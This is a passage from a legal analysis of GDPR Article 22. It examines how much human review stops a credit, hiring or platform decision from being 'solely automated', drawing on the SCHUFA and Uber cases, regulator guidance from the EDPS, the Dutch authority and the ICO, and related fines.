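The judgment does not decide the case of the bank in the earlier example, which calculates its own scores and has its own clerk confirm the refusals. The court's answer refers to a "third party" that receives the score, and the judges stressed that three parties were involved. Part of their concern also does not apply when a single bank does both, because it knows how it calculated the score and can explain it.

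Pikamäe's opinion supports extending the reasoning to banks that do their own scoring. He noted that Article 22 does not specify whether one body or several must carry out the profiling, scoring and lending, and that companies delegate these tasks for economic and organisational reasons. It would be odd if a bank could escape Article 22 by bringing its scoring in-house while a clerk confirmed the same refusals as before.

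A court could reach that result by treating the internal score as the decision. It could also treat the refusal as the decision and find that the clerk contributed too little to count. The second approach is closer to the text, since the bank is responsible for both steps and no outside agency is involved. But the court would then have to say how much the clerk must contribute, which SCHUFA left open. Regulators have tried to answer this with their own criteria. The same uncertainty arises when a user confirms an action that an AI agent has prepared.

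### What the lender still owes

The ruling places the duty to comply with Article 22 on the agency "rather than just on the lender", according to *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird. The judges left open whether a lender's refusal can also be a solely automated decision. If the lender's software rejects every applicant with a low score, the refusal itself meets the conditions of Article 22. The lender then needs an exception too, and under the contract exception it must offer a human review.

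A reviewer at the lender may decide to lend after all, but normally can't correct the agency's data or recalculate the score. Pikamäe used this to justify making the agency responsible. Generally, only the agency can rectify or erase the data, and a wrong score can harm the same person at many lenders. An applicant with a stranger's debts on her record therefore needs the agency to remove them and the lender to reopen her case.

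If the lender's staff really do decide, it owes no Article 22 review, only the GDPR's general duties.

### The explanation owed: Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Once a score counts as a decision, the agency has to give the person meaningful information about the logic behind it. Case C-203/22 concerned how much information the agency must give. Biltgen described the facts in November 2024, while the case was pending. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment. When she asked the agency for an explanation, it gave her information indicating a particularly high credit rating. The Administrative Court in Vienna saw clear signs that the information was wrong, and asked the CJEU whether she was entitled to enough detail to check it.

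Advocate General Richard de la Tour, in his opinion of 12 September 2024, thought the agency should tell her which method and criteria it had used and how it had weighted them, so that she could check whether her data were accurate and whether the result followed from them. He thought the agency would not have to hand over the algorithm, which he considered too technical to help her. The Court's judgment of 27 February 2025 likewise entitled her to understand which of her data the agency had used and how.

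SCHUFA gave OQ a score and a general outline of its method, which would hardly meet this standard. The Munich order, issued two days before the judgment, held that SCHUFA did not have to disclose individual data fields or their exact weighting. At least the holding on data fields is now difficult to defend, because a person can't understand how the agency used her data without knowing which data it used.

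The Munich court also held that this right to information arises only if there has been an automated decision under Article 22, and that the consumer had not shown one. Under that approach, an applicant must prove that a lender relied on her score before the agency has to explain it. Even a full explanation would not help her prove reliance, because it would cover how the agency calculated the score, not how the lender used it.

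SCHUFA has since become more open about its scoring. *Umbruch in der Score-Welt* (Blasek, 2025) lists the CJEU and a planned German law among the reasons for the company's transparency initiative. According to Huertas, SCHUFA introduced a comprehensive reform of its scoring method on 17 March 2026. People can find a wrong entry more easily if they understand their score, but this doesn't make lenders rely on the score less.

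### Section 31 and its replacement

An agency whose scores count as decisions needs an exception to Article 22. In the Wiesbaden court's view, the only exception SCHUFA could rely on was the one for decisions authorised by national law, and the only such law was section 31 of the BDSG. This section allows businesses to use a score for decisions about contracts if the data are demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method and are not only addresses. It also limits which unpaid debts may count. For instance, a debt that the person disputes generally counts only once a court has confirmed it.

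The Wiesbaden court doubted that section 31 was enough, because the section regulates the use of scores and not their production. Pikamäe went further, considering it incompatible with the GDPR. Section 31 also covers decisions that humans make, which Article 22 does not, and he found no other GDPR provision that allowed Germany to adopt it. In his view, it also gave the financial sector's interests priority in every case, although the GDPR requires a balance that can take account of individual circumstances.

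The CJEU left the final assessment of section 31 to the Wiesbaden court but set requirements for any national law of this kind. Besides the safeguards in Article 22(3), the law must require measures against errors and discrimination. It may not fix in advance the balance between the interests of agencies and consumers. If section 31 failed these requirements, SCHUFA would have no legal basis and would automatically be in breach of Article 22.

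The German cabinet responded to the ruling within two months, approving a bill in February 2024 to replace section 31 with a new section 37a. The bill reached the Bundestag, the federal parliament, in March but did not become law before the next election. According to a paper of the Bavarian state parliament, the Bundestag adopted a largely similar section 37a on 17 April 2026, together with a law on consumer credit.

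The industry disagrees about whether the new section 37a solves the problem. SCHUFA described it as a secure legal framework for scoring in a lobbying register entry on the first bill, *Umsetzung der Transparenzanforderungen gewährleisten, Klarstellung d. Zweckbegrenzung der zur Score-Erstellung genutzten Daten* (2024). In *Änderungen des §37a BDSG für mehr Rechtssicherheit* (2024), its competitor CRIF considered parts of the same draft contrary to EU law. Two months before the vote, the digital industry association Bitkom (2026) thought the wording of the later version still failed to provide legal certainty, and it objected to an absolute ban on using address data.

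CRIF's objection could bring section 37a before the CJEU, because a national law that conflicts with the GDPR cannot serve as an exception. According to the Bavarian paper, a court in Lübeck already referred another question about credit agencies in September 2025. That question is whether companies may send customer data to agencies in bulk without consent, not what "solely" means.

If section 37a is valid, a German credit agency that respects the safeguards can lawfully produce scores even for lenders that draw strongly on them. The agency then has less reason to argue that people at the lender make the real decision. A lender that wants to avoid Article 22 for its own refusals still has to show that its staff make the real decision.

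## What regulators require of the human

In SCHUFA, the CJEU did not define how much a person has to contribute before a decision stops being solely automated. Data protection authorities have been working on a definition since 2017 and agree on its core, but most of what they have published is advice.

### WP251 and "fabricating human involvement"

The oldest test comes from the Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU data protection authorities. The Working Party issued draft guidelines on 17 October 2017, according to Hunton's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, and adopted the final version (WP251) in February 2018. The European Data Protection Board took over from the Working Party when the GDPR took effect in May 2018. It endorsed the guidelines then and doesn't appear to have replaced them since.

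The best-known sentence, "the controller cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement", was already in the draft, and Privacy International welcomed it there. According to the Working Party, Article 22 still applies if an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any real influence on the result. It does not apply if the software in effect makes a recommendation, which a person reviews, taking other factors into account before deciding.

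Under WP251, the controller must ensure that human oversight is meaningful rather than a token gesture. The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The controller should also record in its impact assessment how far people are involved and at what stage. The Spanish authority, the AEPD, used much the same test in its 2020 guide on AI, requiring significant rather than symbolic action by a competent person with authority to change the decision.

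A bank clerk who has only a "confirm" button clearly fails this test, since she has no authority. A clerk who can send a case back but sees nothing except a score also fails. The test is less helpful for a reviewer who has full authority and the whole file but only 43 seconds to read it, because the Working Party did not mention time. It also did not mention managers who discourage disagreement with the software.

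### What the Dutch authority adds

The Dutch data protection authority went into more detail in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention*, a draft published in March 2025. It drew on the European guidelines, scientific literature, a few court decisions and its own staff's experience, and discussed the text with other European authorities. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* reports that the draft has 22 pages and covers human factors, technology and design, process, and governance, with questions for organisations under each heading. The final version followed on 23 July 2025.

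According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, human assessors have to consider all relevant factors, including ones beyond the algorithm's inputs. Suppose a bank's software refuses a woman a loan because her income is too low, but she has just signed a contract for a better-paid job. A clerk who checks the software's inputs will find them correct. The clerk can reach a different result only by also considering information the software didn't use, such as the new contract.

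The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also considers the reviewer's working conditions. When it announced its final guidance, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), it warned that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the outcome.

### Working conditions in the EDPS documents

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, has written the most about those conditions. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a report on human oversight, adopts four conditions from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer needs a technical means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the freedom to overrule the system, and "fitting intentions", meaning that she tries to protect the people affected.

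The last two conditions depend heavily on the employer. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Its advisers had formal authority to change a classification, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Under WP251, one could argue that those advisers had authority, but the EDPS concludes that they could not meaningfully monitor the system.

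The EDPS also proposes that where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were operating autonomously and build effective oversight around it. This presumption resembles the CJEU's concern with lenders that "draw strongly" on a score, but the EDPS states that it isn't interpreting the law. The presumption is guidance on how cautiously to design a process, and does not by itself bring the process under Article 22.

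In May 2026 the EDPS turned its analysis into a list of controls, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The controls include a maximum workload per shift, no other duties during review, and breaks after high-stakes or distressing decisions. Reviewers should be able to halt the whole system without risk of reprisal if they suspect a general fault. For decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, more than one person should review the case independently, with a set procedure for resolving disagreements.

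### The UK definition and the draft guidance

In the EU, these tests are interpretations of the word "solely". The UK has written a version of the test into law. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* reports that new Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR on 5 February 2026, without retroactive effect. They permit more automated decisions than before if the controller offers safeguards.

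Article 22A counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. A British employer can therefore no longer argue that even an empty human step takes a decision outside the rule. The article does not explain what makes involvement meaningful, but it requires the controller to consider how far the decision rests on profiling. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft guidance chapter dated 31 March, explains that this is because profiling is often so complex that a reviewer finds it difficult to explain or challenge the result.

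The draft sets out five criteria. The person should assess the decision when doing so can still affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, and have the discretion and authority to change it. She should be trained to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and she should consider the data and factors on which the decision was based. The ICO expects her to apply the criteria to every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks are not enough.

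The ICO uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice, as described in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026). In the draft, the controller "must" ensure that human involvement is active and comes before it applies the decision, but the five criteria and the duty to keep a record carry only a "should". An employer could presumably show meaningful involvement in some other way, though it is hard to see how it could if the reviewer had no authority.

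One of the ICO's examples suggests that the review doesn't have to be elaborate. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a certain number of times, and a personnel manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement, although the manager looks at the same data as the system and the ICO does not mention her asking the employee for an explanation. The Dutch authority would probably want to know whether she had considered reasons for the lateness, such as a cancelled train.

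The UK guidance on automated decisions is not final. The ICO took comments on the draft until 29 May 2026 and expected to publish the final version in winter 2026. The new Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, as DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) announced, but its reports still use the abbreviation ICO. On 13 November, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still called the guidance forthcoming. The previous version remains available until the new one is complete.

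### The criteria compared

The table compares WP251 with the UK draft's section on solely automated decisions. The last column lists points on which the EDPS or the Dutch authority goes further or is more specific.

| Criterion | WP251 | UK draft | Further points from the EDPS and the Dutch authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the result | Authority to change the decision | Discretion and authority to alter it | EDPS: the job description states the power to override |
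| Competence | Competence to change the decision | Training in the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | EDPS: practice on known failures of the system |
| Information beyond the score | All the relevant data | The data and factors behind the decision | Dutch authority: factors the algorithm did not use |
| Time | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | EDPS: maximum workload per shift. Dutch authority: warning about time pressure |
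| Moment of review | The controller records the stage | Before the controller applies the decision | EDPS: before the output takes effect |
| Independence from pressure | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | EDPS: no reprisals for stopping the system |
| Records | Degree and stage of human involvement | How the human was involved | EDPS: a log of every override |

The requirements are weakest on time and pressure. The example in Section 2, with four reviewers and 10,000 refusals a week, would satisfy the wording of WP251 and the UK draft on authority, training and timing. A regulator would have to object indirectly, by arguing that nobody can consider all the relevant data in 43 seconds. That argument seems sound for a loan file, but the controller can answer that most of its files are easy.

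### Which documents bind

Controllers in the EU must follow Article 22 and the CJEU's interpretation of it. British controllers must follow Article 22A, and Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation which cases do or don't have meaningful human involvement. WP251, the national guidance and the EDPS documents are only advisory. A court may find them persuasive, but it can interpret "solely" for itself.

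*Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) reports that several respondents to the Dutch consultation asked what legal status the guidance would have. Others wanted the authority to define a "decision" and to explain when a decision significantly affects someone, since the criteria for the reviewer matter only if Article 22 is relevant.

Advice can still have practical consequences when the body that wrote it also enforces the law. In October 2024, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that Dutch authorities may use software to select people for closer examination without a specific law, provided they investigate and address the risk of discrimination beforehand, reassess it periodically, and have a person decide, with meaningful involvement, whether the selection has consequences for anyone. The regulator later asked the Dutch tax administration for a plan.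 Its explanation of the request, *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken*, repeated these conditions and cited the regulator's own guidance on human intervention. The tax administration could dispute that guidance in court, but in the meantime the regulator applies it.

The EDPS documents carry the least legal weight for a bank or a private employer. The EDPS wrote the checklist for EU institutions, which have their own data protection regulation, and offers it for self-assessment, not as a formal test of compliance. A company does not break the law merely by having no workload quota.

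In the UK, the ICO's guidance will feed into a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. According to Rijo, the regulator takes such a code into account when it enforces the law. In October 2026 the ICO was still collecting evidence for the code, including on AI agents.

### What employers told the ICO

Recruitment is where a regulator has most directly compared its criteria with what organisations do. For *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO stresses that this was not an audit or an investigation.

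The tools these employers used commonly produce a "fit" score. The software analyses a candidate's written application or skills test and rates her on qualities the recruiter has chosen and weighted, such as adaptability or resourcefulness. Most employers regarded the score only as support for their hiring managers, who selected candidates manually.

The ICO was not convinced, because it frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. Managers used the scores to find the best-rated candidates and read their applications, while the others were rejected on the score alone. Many employers were therefore probably making solely automated decisions without the required safeguards.

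ICO's *Key findings* describes this result as a snapshot. The ICO did not name employers or tools, and it studied processes rather than outcomes for candidates, so it cannot say how many good applicants missed out on a job this way. Employers that volunteer to talk to a regulator are also unlikely to be typical, and if they tend to be more careful than others, the problem is larger elsewhere.

Some employers don't claim to have a human reviewer. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British personnel and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely. These employers plainly owe the safeguards, because there is no human review that could be argued to be "meaningful".

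The ICO says the other employers can either accept that their decisions are solely automated and offer the safeguards, or change the process so that a person is meaningfully involved in each decision about each candidate. It also expects developers of these tools to review how they design and market them.

### One applicant under two reviews

Suppose Asha applies to be a shift supervisor at a warehouse. A recruitment tool asks her five written questions, each worth 20 points, and gives her 38 points, which puts her in the red group for candidates below 45. Because of a technical fault, the tool never saved her fifth answer and scored it as zero. Her other four answers averaged 9.5 points, so an equally good fifth answer would have brought her to 47.5, in the amber group. The tool also doesn't read CVs, and Asha's shows that she led a team of 12 for four years.

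In the token review, a manager sorts 250 candidates by score, reads the green applications, selects all the red ones and clicks "reject". She has the authority to keep any candidate in the process. She has attended the training, could have opened Asha's answers and CV, and clicks before the rejection goes out. The system records her name and the time. The employer can document that the review meets most of the criteria in the table, but the manager has not assessed Asha's application or taken any of its contents into account. The ICO would treat the rejection as solely automated, as it did in its example of a manager who only glances at the red candidates.

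Asha would then be entitled to the UK safeguards, so the employer would have to tell her about the decision, let her make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention. In the EU, the employer would also need to meet one of the three exceptions in Article 22(2).

In the real review, the manager opens Asha's application, notices the missing answer and looks at the CV. She may ignore the score and invite Asha to an interview, or she may reject her, for example because the job requires a forklift licence Asha doesn't have. If rejected, Asha receives the same letter as after the token review, but a person has made the decision. The criteria protect Asha's chance of a different result but do not guarantee one.

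A less obvious case is a manager who reads the five answer fields carefully but has no access to the CV. She would notice the blank answer and would have considered the data behind the score, so her review may satisfy the UK draft's criteria. But she would not know about the four years of experience. Her review falls short under the Dutch approach because she could not weigh anything the tool had left out.

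### Whether a procedure can show that someone thought

A manager could open Asha's application, leave it on the screen for three minutes and reject her without reading it. The employer's records would look the same as after a careful review. Authority, training and time allow a reviewer to think about a case, but they don't show that the reviewer did. An employer could even use the criteria to make rubber-stamp approval look more convincing.

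The EDPS partly accepts this objection. It defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, rather than a procedural formality. Under that definition, an organisation has to examine what its reviewers achieve, and the EDPS describes several ways to do this.

One way to prevent rubber-stamping is to have the reviewer record her own judgement before she sees the software's. If the manager rates Asha's answers before seeing the tool's score, she can't simply copy it. This works only where there is time for it, and the reviewer has to do much of the work that the tool was meant to save.

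Another method is to plant errors. In airport security, Threat Image Projection inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and tells the screener at once whether she found them. An employer could add ten invented applications with strong answers and wrongly low scores. If managers reject all ten, they aren't reading the red applications. The EDPS recommends such tests where they don't impair the reviewers' work or affect real people. It also suggests testing reviewers without the software and having auditors examine a sample of the decision logs, for instance 10%, that includes both favourable and unfavourable outcomes.

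These checks answer the objection fairly well for a group of reviewers, and are better evidence than an override rate. But Asha wants to know about one decision, and a manager who finds nine of ten planted errors may still have missed an error in her case.

In a single case, the written reason is probably the best evidence that a person reviewed the file. Under the UK draft, an employer should record how the human was involved, but might record only a name and a time. Someone who never opened the file could write "Score below threshold", but could hardly write that the fifth answer is missing and the applicant has no forklift licence.

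## How courts and authorities have treated claimed human review

Written reasons matter most when a controller has to defend its process in court. In an Amsterdam dispute over deactivated drivers, Uber could describe its review procedure in some detail, but it lost on appeal against three of the four drivers because it could not show what its employees had done in their cases.

### What the District Court accepted in 2021

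Uber had deactivated the four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. They sued in Amsterdam because the Dutch company Uber B.V. owns the Uber app. According to *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber* (van Helden, 2021), the company accused drivers of posing as both passenger and driver to collect cancellation fees, or of manipulating the app to spot expensive rides before accepting them.

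Uber denied that software had made the decisions. It said its software only detected possible fraud, and that a specialised team then investigated each signal under internal protocols, using its own knowledge and experience. Two employees had to agree before the team deactivated an account. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention" and rejected the drivers' claim under Article 22.

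The court didn't need evidence of what the team had done, because the drivers had not contested Uber's description. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven. Gellert and colleagues considered the case clear-cut anyway, because a whole team took the decisions. But the size of a team is weak evidence of the quality of its review, since two employees would also decide unanimously if they both clicked "confirm" after every fraud signal.

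The drivers' organisations objected that the 2021 rulings unduly put the burden of proof on workers, according to Vice's *Landmark Ruling Forces Uber to Share Data With Drivers in the Netherlands*. Deactivated drivers can't know whether anyone at Uber opened their file, so they have little evidence to contest the company's account.

A few weeks earlier, the same court had reached the opposite result in a separate case. Uber did not defend that case, whereas in the later one the drivers did not contradict Uber's account of human involvement. Lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2022) date the earlier judgment to 24 February 2021. The court held that Uber had deactivated the drivers by solely automated decisions, and IAPP's *Uber should reinstate drivers removed by automated process, court says* reports that the court said five British drivers and one Dutch driver should be reinstated. Uber said it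 had been unaware of the case and called the default judgment "automatic and not considered".

In March 2021, the District Court ruled against Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, over financial penalties that its software imposed on drivers when it classified a ride as invalid. The court treated these penalties as fully automated decisions with a significant effect and ordered Ola to explain the main criteria behind them. Claims about Ola's other systems, including its earning profiles and its detection of irregularities, failed because the drivers had not proved a significant effect.

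### What changed on appeal

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal issued three judgments on Uber and Ola. In the deactivation case, the drivers argued that no meaningful human intervention had taken place, so Uber could no longer rely on its account of human review being uncontested.

BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary, describes the process Uber said it used. Software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect fraud, and two members of the operational risk team took the final step. Internal protocols required them to analyse facts and circumstances beyond the software's information. Employees who actually followed those protocols would probably meet most of the criteria regulators have published.

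For three of the drivers, the Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown its human reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Turner (2023), a barrister who had assisted the drivers' lawyer in the Ola case, stresses that the court made this finding on the facts and overturned the first judgment on this point.

Some of the evidence came from Uber's own communications. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) reports that the company's privacy statement confirmed that it made automated decisions when it deactivated users identified as fraudsters. Its messages to the drivers were very general and named no specific conduct. An employee who has confirmed a particular fraud can normally state what the driver did, so a vague message suggests that nobody had to put the finding into words. But a company may also keep its messages vague to avoid revealing how it detects fraud.

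Uber had also not made clear what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers in Kraków had, according to a translated passage in Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), a statement by the group that brought the cases in support of the drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of one of the Uber judgments, mentions the lack of examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a blocked driver before deciding whether to make the deactivation permanent.

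The team's location in Kraków is the weakest of these points, since a competent person can read a file anywhere. Figures on how often the team cleared flagged drivers would have helped Uber much more than a different location. If the team had cleared 300 of every 1,000 drivers the software flagged, for example, Uber could have shown that its employees often changed the outcome. It would still have needed some record of what they did in the cases before the court.

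Uber offered protocols describing what its employees were supposed to do, but it did not explain how the employees had influenced the decisions about the three drivers. The Court of Appeal saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side.

### The driver whose review counted

The fourth driver, whom BDK Advokati calls plaintiff 3, lost. Uber said it had held a personal interview with this driver before the deactivation, and nobody disputed that. The table compares the two outcomes, based on BDK Advokati's account.

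| | Plaintiffs 1, 2 and 4 | Plaintiff 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's message | No specific details of the breach | Information about the behaviour behind the deactivation |
| Contact before deactivation | No evidence of any | A personal interview |
| Human involvement | Not sufficiently explained | Sufficiently plausible |
| Request for information about automated decision-making | Uber wrongly refused it | Not sufficiently shown that Uber wrongly refused it |

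Uber again benefited from the rule about uncontested statements, as it had in 2021, but this time the statement concerned one driver and one event. Plaintiff 3 knew whether the interview had taken place and so could have denied the statement, whereas none of the four could know what the risk team did with their files.

BDK Advokati concludes from the judgment that people must have a real opportunity to express their view before the controller decides. That seems to go too far, because the right to be heard in Article 22(3) is not a condition of human involvement. A reviewer could study the trip records for an hour, find an innocent explanation and clear the driver without calling them. In the Uber case, the interview was evidence that a person had taken part.

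An interview with the driver is also imperfect evidence of meaningful human review, because an employee could hold it after the team has already decided, or could just read out the software's finding and note the driver's denial.

### The explanation that depends on the review

The finding on human involvement also determined what each driver could learn. *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch case note by Metikoš (2023), explains that the Court of Appeal limited the right to information about a system's logic to solely automated decisions. Uber therefore had to give three drivers the factors behind their deactivation and the weight of those factors at an aggregate level. It could not cite trade secrets as grounds for withholding everything, because a complete refusal was neither proportionate nor necessary.

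Metikoš finds the court's reading of Article 15 too narrow. The court relied on the English and French versions of the text, but he thinks both also allow a broader reading. He notes that the Austrian data protection authority granted an Article 15 request in 2020 even though the decision was not solely automated. He prefers the Austrian approach because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision.

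The narrow reading makes it hard for drivers to challenge a nominal human approval, much as the Munich court's order on SCHUFA did for borrowers. To show that the review had no substance, a driver needs to know what the software reported and how much the reviewers added. Drivers can still request a copy of their personal data, which may include a reviewer's notes.

Uber did not immediately give the drivers the explanation they had won on appeal. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court held that Uber had failed to comply with the appeal judgment in the case of two drivers, and the company had to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU.

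Worker Info Exchange reports that, in the other appeal judgments, the court recognised automated decisions beyond deactivation, in Uber's pricing and allocation of rides and in Ola's earning profiles and "fraud probability scores". The judges reasoned that Uber applies its pricing system to every passenger a driver carries, so a series of small decisions determines the driver's income.

A later collective action avoids the dispute about reviewers, because a company can hardly claim that an employee reviews every fare. In WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons, a Dutch foundation claims that Uber sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human intervention. It seeks compensation for people who have driven for Uber in seven countries since 1 December 2020. If the court accepts that no human intervenes, the parties will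 argue about whether the decisions significantly affect drivers and whether an exception applies. The foundation says none does.

### The €825 million fine on Uber

The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber €824,990,000 over deactivations that no person reviewed. It made the decision on 17 August 2026 and announced it on 21 August. The case began when 171 French drivers complained to the French authority, the CNIL, through the human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The Dutch authority took over the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

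According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours or accepting trips without intending to complete them. Low customer ratings also led to temporary deactivation, and to permanent deactivation if they persisted. The Dutch authority found that Uber had breached Article 22 and the duty to inform drivers under Article 13.

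*Automated decisions* (2026), published by the French authority CNIL, explains that the decisions were automated because of the "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The fine therefore does not show how much human review is enough.

In its defence, Uber told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review, Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Human review before permanent deactivation does not answer the finding on fraud, which, as the CNIL describes it, covers only temporary deactivations. If a person reviews the file three days after the software blocks the account, the driver has already lost three days' income. The claim that suspensions were brief is more relevant to whether they affected drivers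 significantly. The CNIL considers that they did, because a blocked driver can't take rides or earn money.

The authority says that computers permanently deactivated some drivers over low ratings, while Uber told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports instead that Uber "no longer" makes permanent deactivations through automated systems alone, which would imply that it once did.

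Uber considers the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. The small number may help it argue for a lower fine, but it also makes missing reviews harder to excuse, since one employee spending ten minutes on each case could have reviewed all 126 in 21 hours. If employees did review them, Uber should be able to produce any records that still exist.

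Uber told the Associated Press that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", and that the company's approach includes human reviews, safeguards and a chance for drivers to appeal (ABC News, *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026). Current policies may matter for the penalty, but they can't show that someone reviewed a deactivation in 2019. Nor can a right to appeal, because an appeal comes after the decision.

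The authority's public summary does not show how the authority dealt with Uber's claim of human review. It also does not show how much of the fine relates to Article 22 and how much to the missing information, as PPC Land (2026) points out. The total fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, less than half the legal maximum of 4%. Uber has appealed. On 8 October 2026 the European Data Protection Board reported that there was no final judicial decision and that Uber had stopped the violations.

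The Court of Appeal's finding on the Kraków team remains a more useful precedent on nominal approval than the fine. The court dealt with final deactivations that two employees had supposedly approved, including one that Uber confirmed by email in August 2020. In the fraud cases, the authority penalised the earlier stage, when the software blocked drivers before anyone had looked at the suspicion.

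### Public bodies whose staff had the last word

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned to use an algorithm that estimated how likely job seekers were to find work and sorted them into groups with high, medium or low chances. The group would influence what support a person could get. Advisers could change the classification and would formally make the final decision in every case.

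The Austrian data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, effective January 2021. The AMS challenged the ban, and in December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court overturned it, relying on the advisers' power to make the final decision. The authority took the case to the Supreme Administrative Court.

On 21 December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, the Supreme Administrative Court set aside the lower court's judgment. It held that even though advisers had the final say, the calculated chance could itself be an automated decision if they drew strongly on it when assigning people to groups. The lower court had not established whether they would. The ruling did not decide whether the AMS could use the algorithm.

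The Austrian court applied SCHUFA within a single organisation, since the AMS both used the algorithm and employed the advisers. If other courts follow it, a bank could not avoid the SCHUFA ruling merely by calculating its own scores instead of getting them from an outside agency.

The AMS case also raised an unusual problem of proof, because the ban came before the system was in full operation. Instructions telling advisers to question the result are some evidence of how advisers will work, but they have the same weakness as Uber's protocols. A trial in which advisers recorded their own assessments first, the method the EDPS describes, would be better evidence.

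Courts can also decide a case without ruling on human involvement. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled on SyRI, a Dutch government system that produced reports on people who might be worth investigating for fraud. The claimants argued that submitting such a report was already an automated decision. According to Biber, the judges agreed that a report significantly affected a person's private life, but they didn't decide whether submitting one met the GDPR's definition of an automated decision. They decided the case on the ground that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

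In 2019 Italy's Administrative Court of Lazio went further under general public law, in a case about software that had assigned thousands of teachers to the wrong posts. Biber reports that the court allowed automation only to assist in administrative decisions, because software could never fully replace the inquiry and judgement of a human official. On that view, a person must really make the decision in Italian administration, whether or not Article 22 applies.

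### When the missing human comes after the decision

In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority announced a €492,000 fine against a financial company that had refused credit card applications by algorithm, without human intervention. Several applicants had good credit ratings. When they asked for reasons, the company did not give them adequate information. The authority reduced the fine because the company had cooperated. The fine was for failing to explain the refusals, so the company's liability did not depend on the quality of any human review.

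In November 2024 the Italian data protection authority fined Foodinho, the Italian company of the delivery service Glovo, €5 million in a case that concerned more than 35,000 delivery riders. The case dealt with the review that people can demand after an automated decision. The authority opened its investigation after a rider died in a road accident in Florence in 2022 and the company sent an automatic message deactivating his account.

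Foodinho used an automated score to give some riders priority when they booked shifts, and software to allocate orders within each shift. The Italian data protection authority found that the company had not implemented the safeguards for automated decisions, which include human review.

### Who has to prove that a person decided

Under Article 150 of the Dutch Code of Civil Procedure, a party must prove the facts it relies on unless a special rule or fairness requires otherwise. A driver who invokes Article 22 of the GDPR would therefore have to prove that no person was meaningfully involved. That is difficult even with a good lawyer, because the company holds the evidence.

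The Court of Appeal ruled against Uber because the company had not explained its employees' role well enough. Slides on Zwenneblog (2023) raise the question of whether the 2023 judgment partly reversed the burden of proof. A less drastic explanation is that a Dutch court can leave the burden with the claimant and still expect the party that holds the facts to give a detailed answer. If the answer is not detailed enough, the court can accept the claimant's version without requiring proof of what happened in the company's office.

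This approach fits the GDPR, which requires a controller to be able to demonstrate that it complies. But drivers first have to contest the company's account, as the 2021 judgment showed, and they need some facts to do so. The Uber drivers could point to a vague message and the absence of any conversation. Those facts would prove less in a loan case, because an applicant usually receives a vague letter and no call even when a clerk has studied the file.

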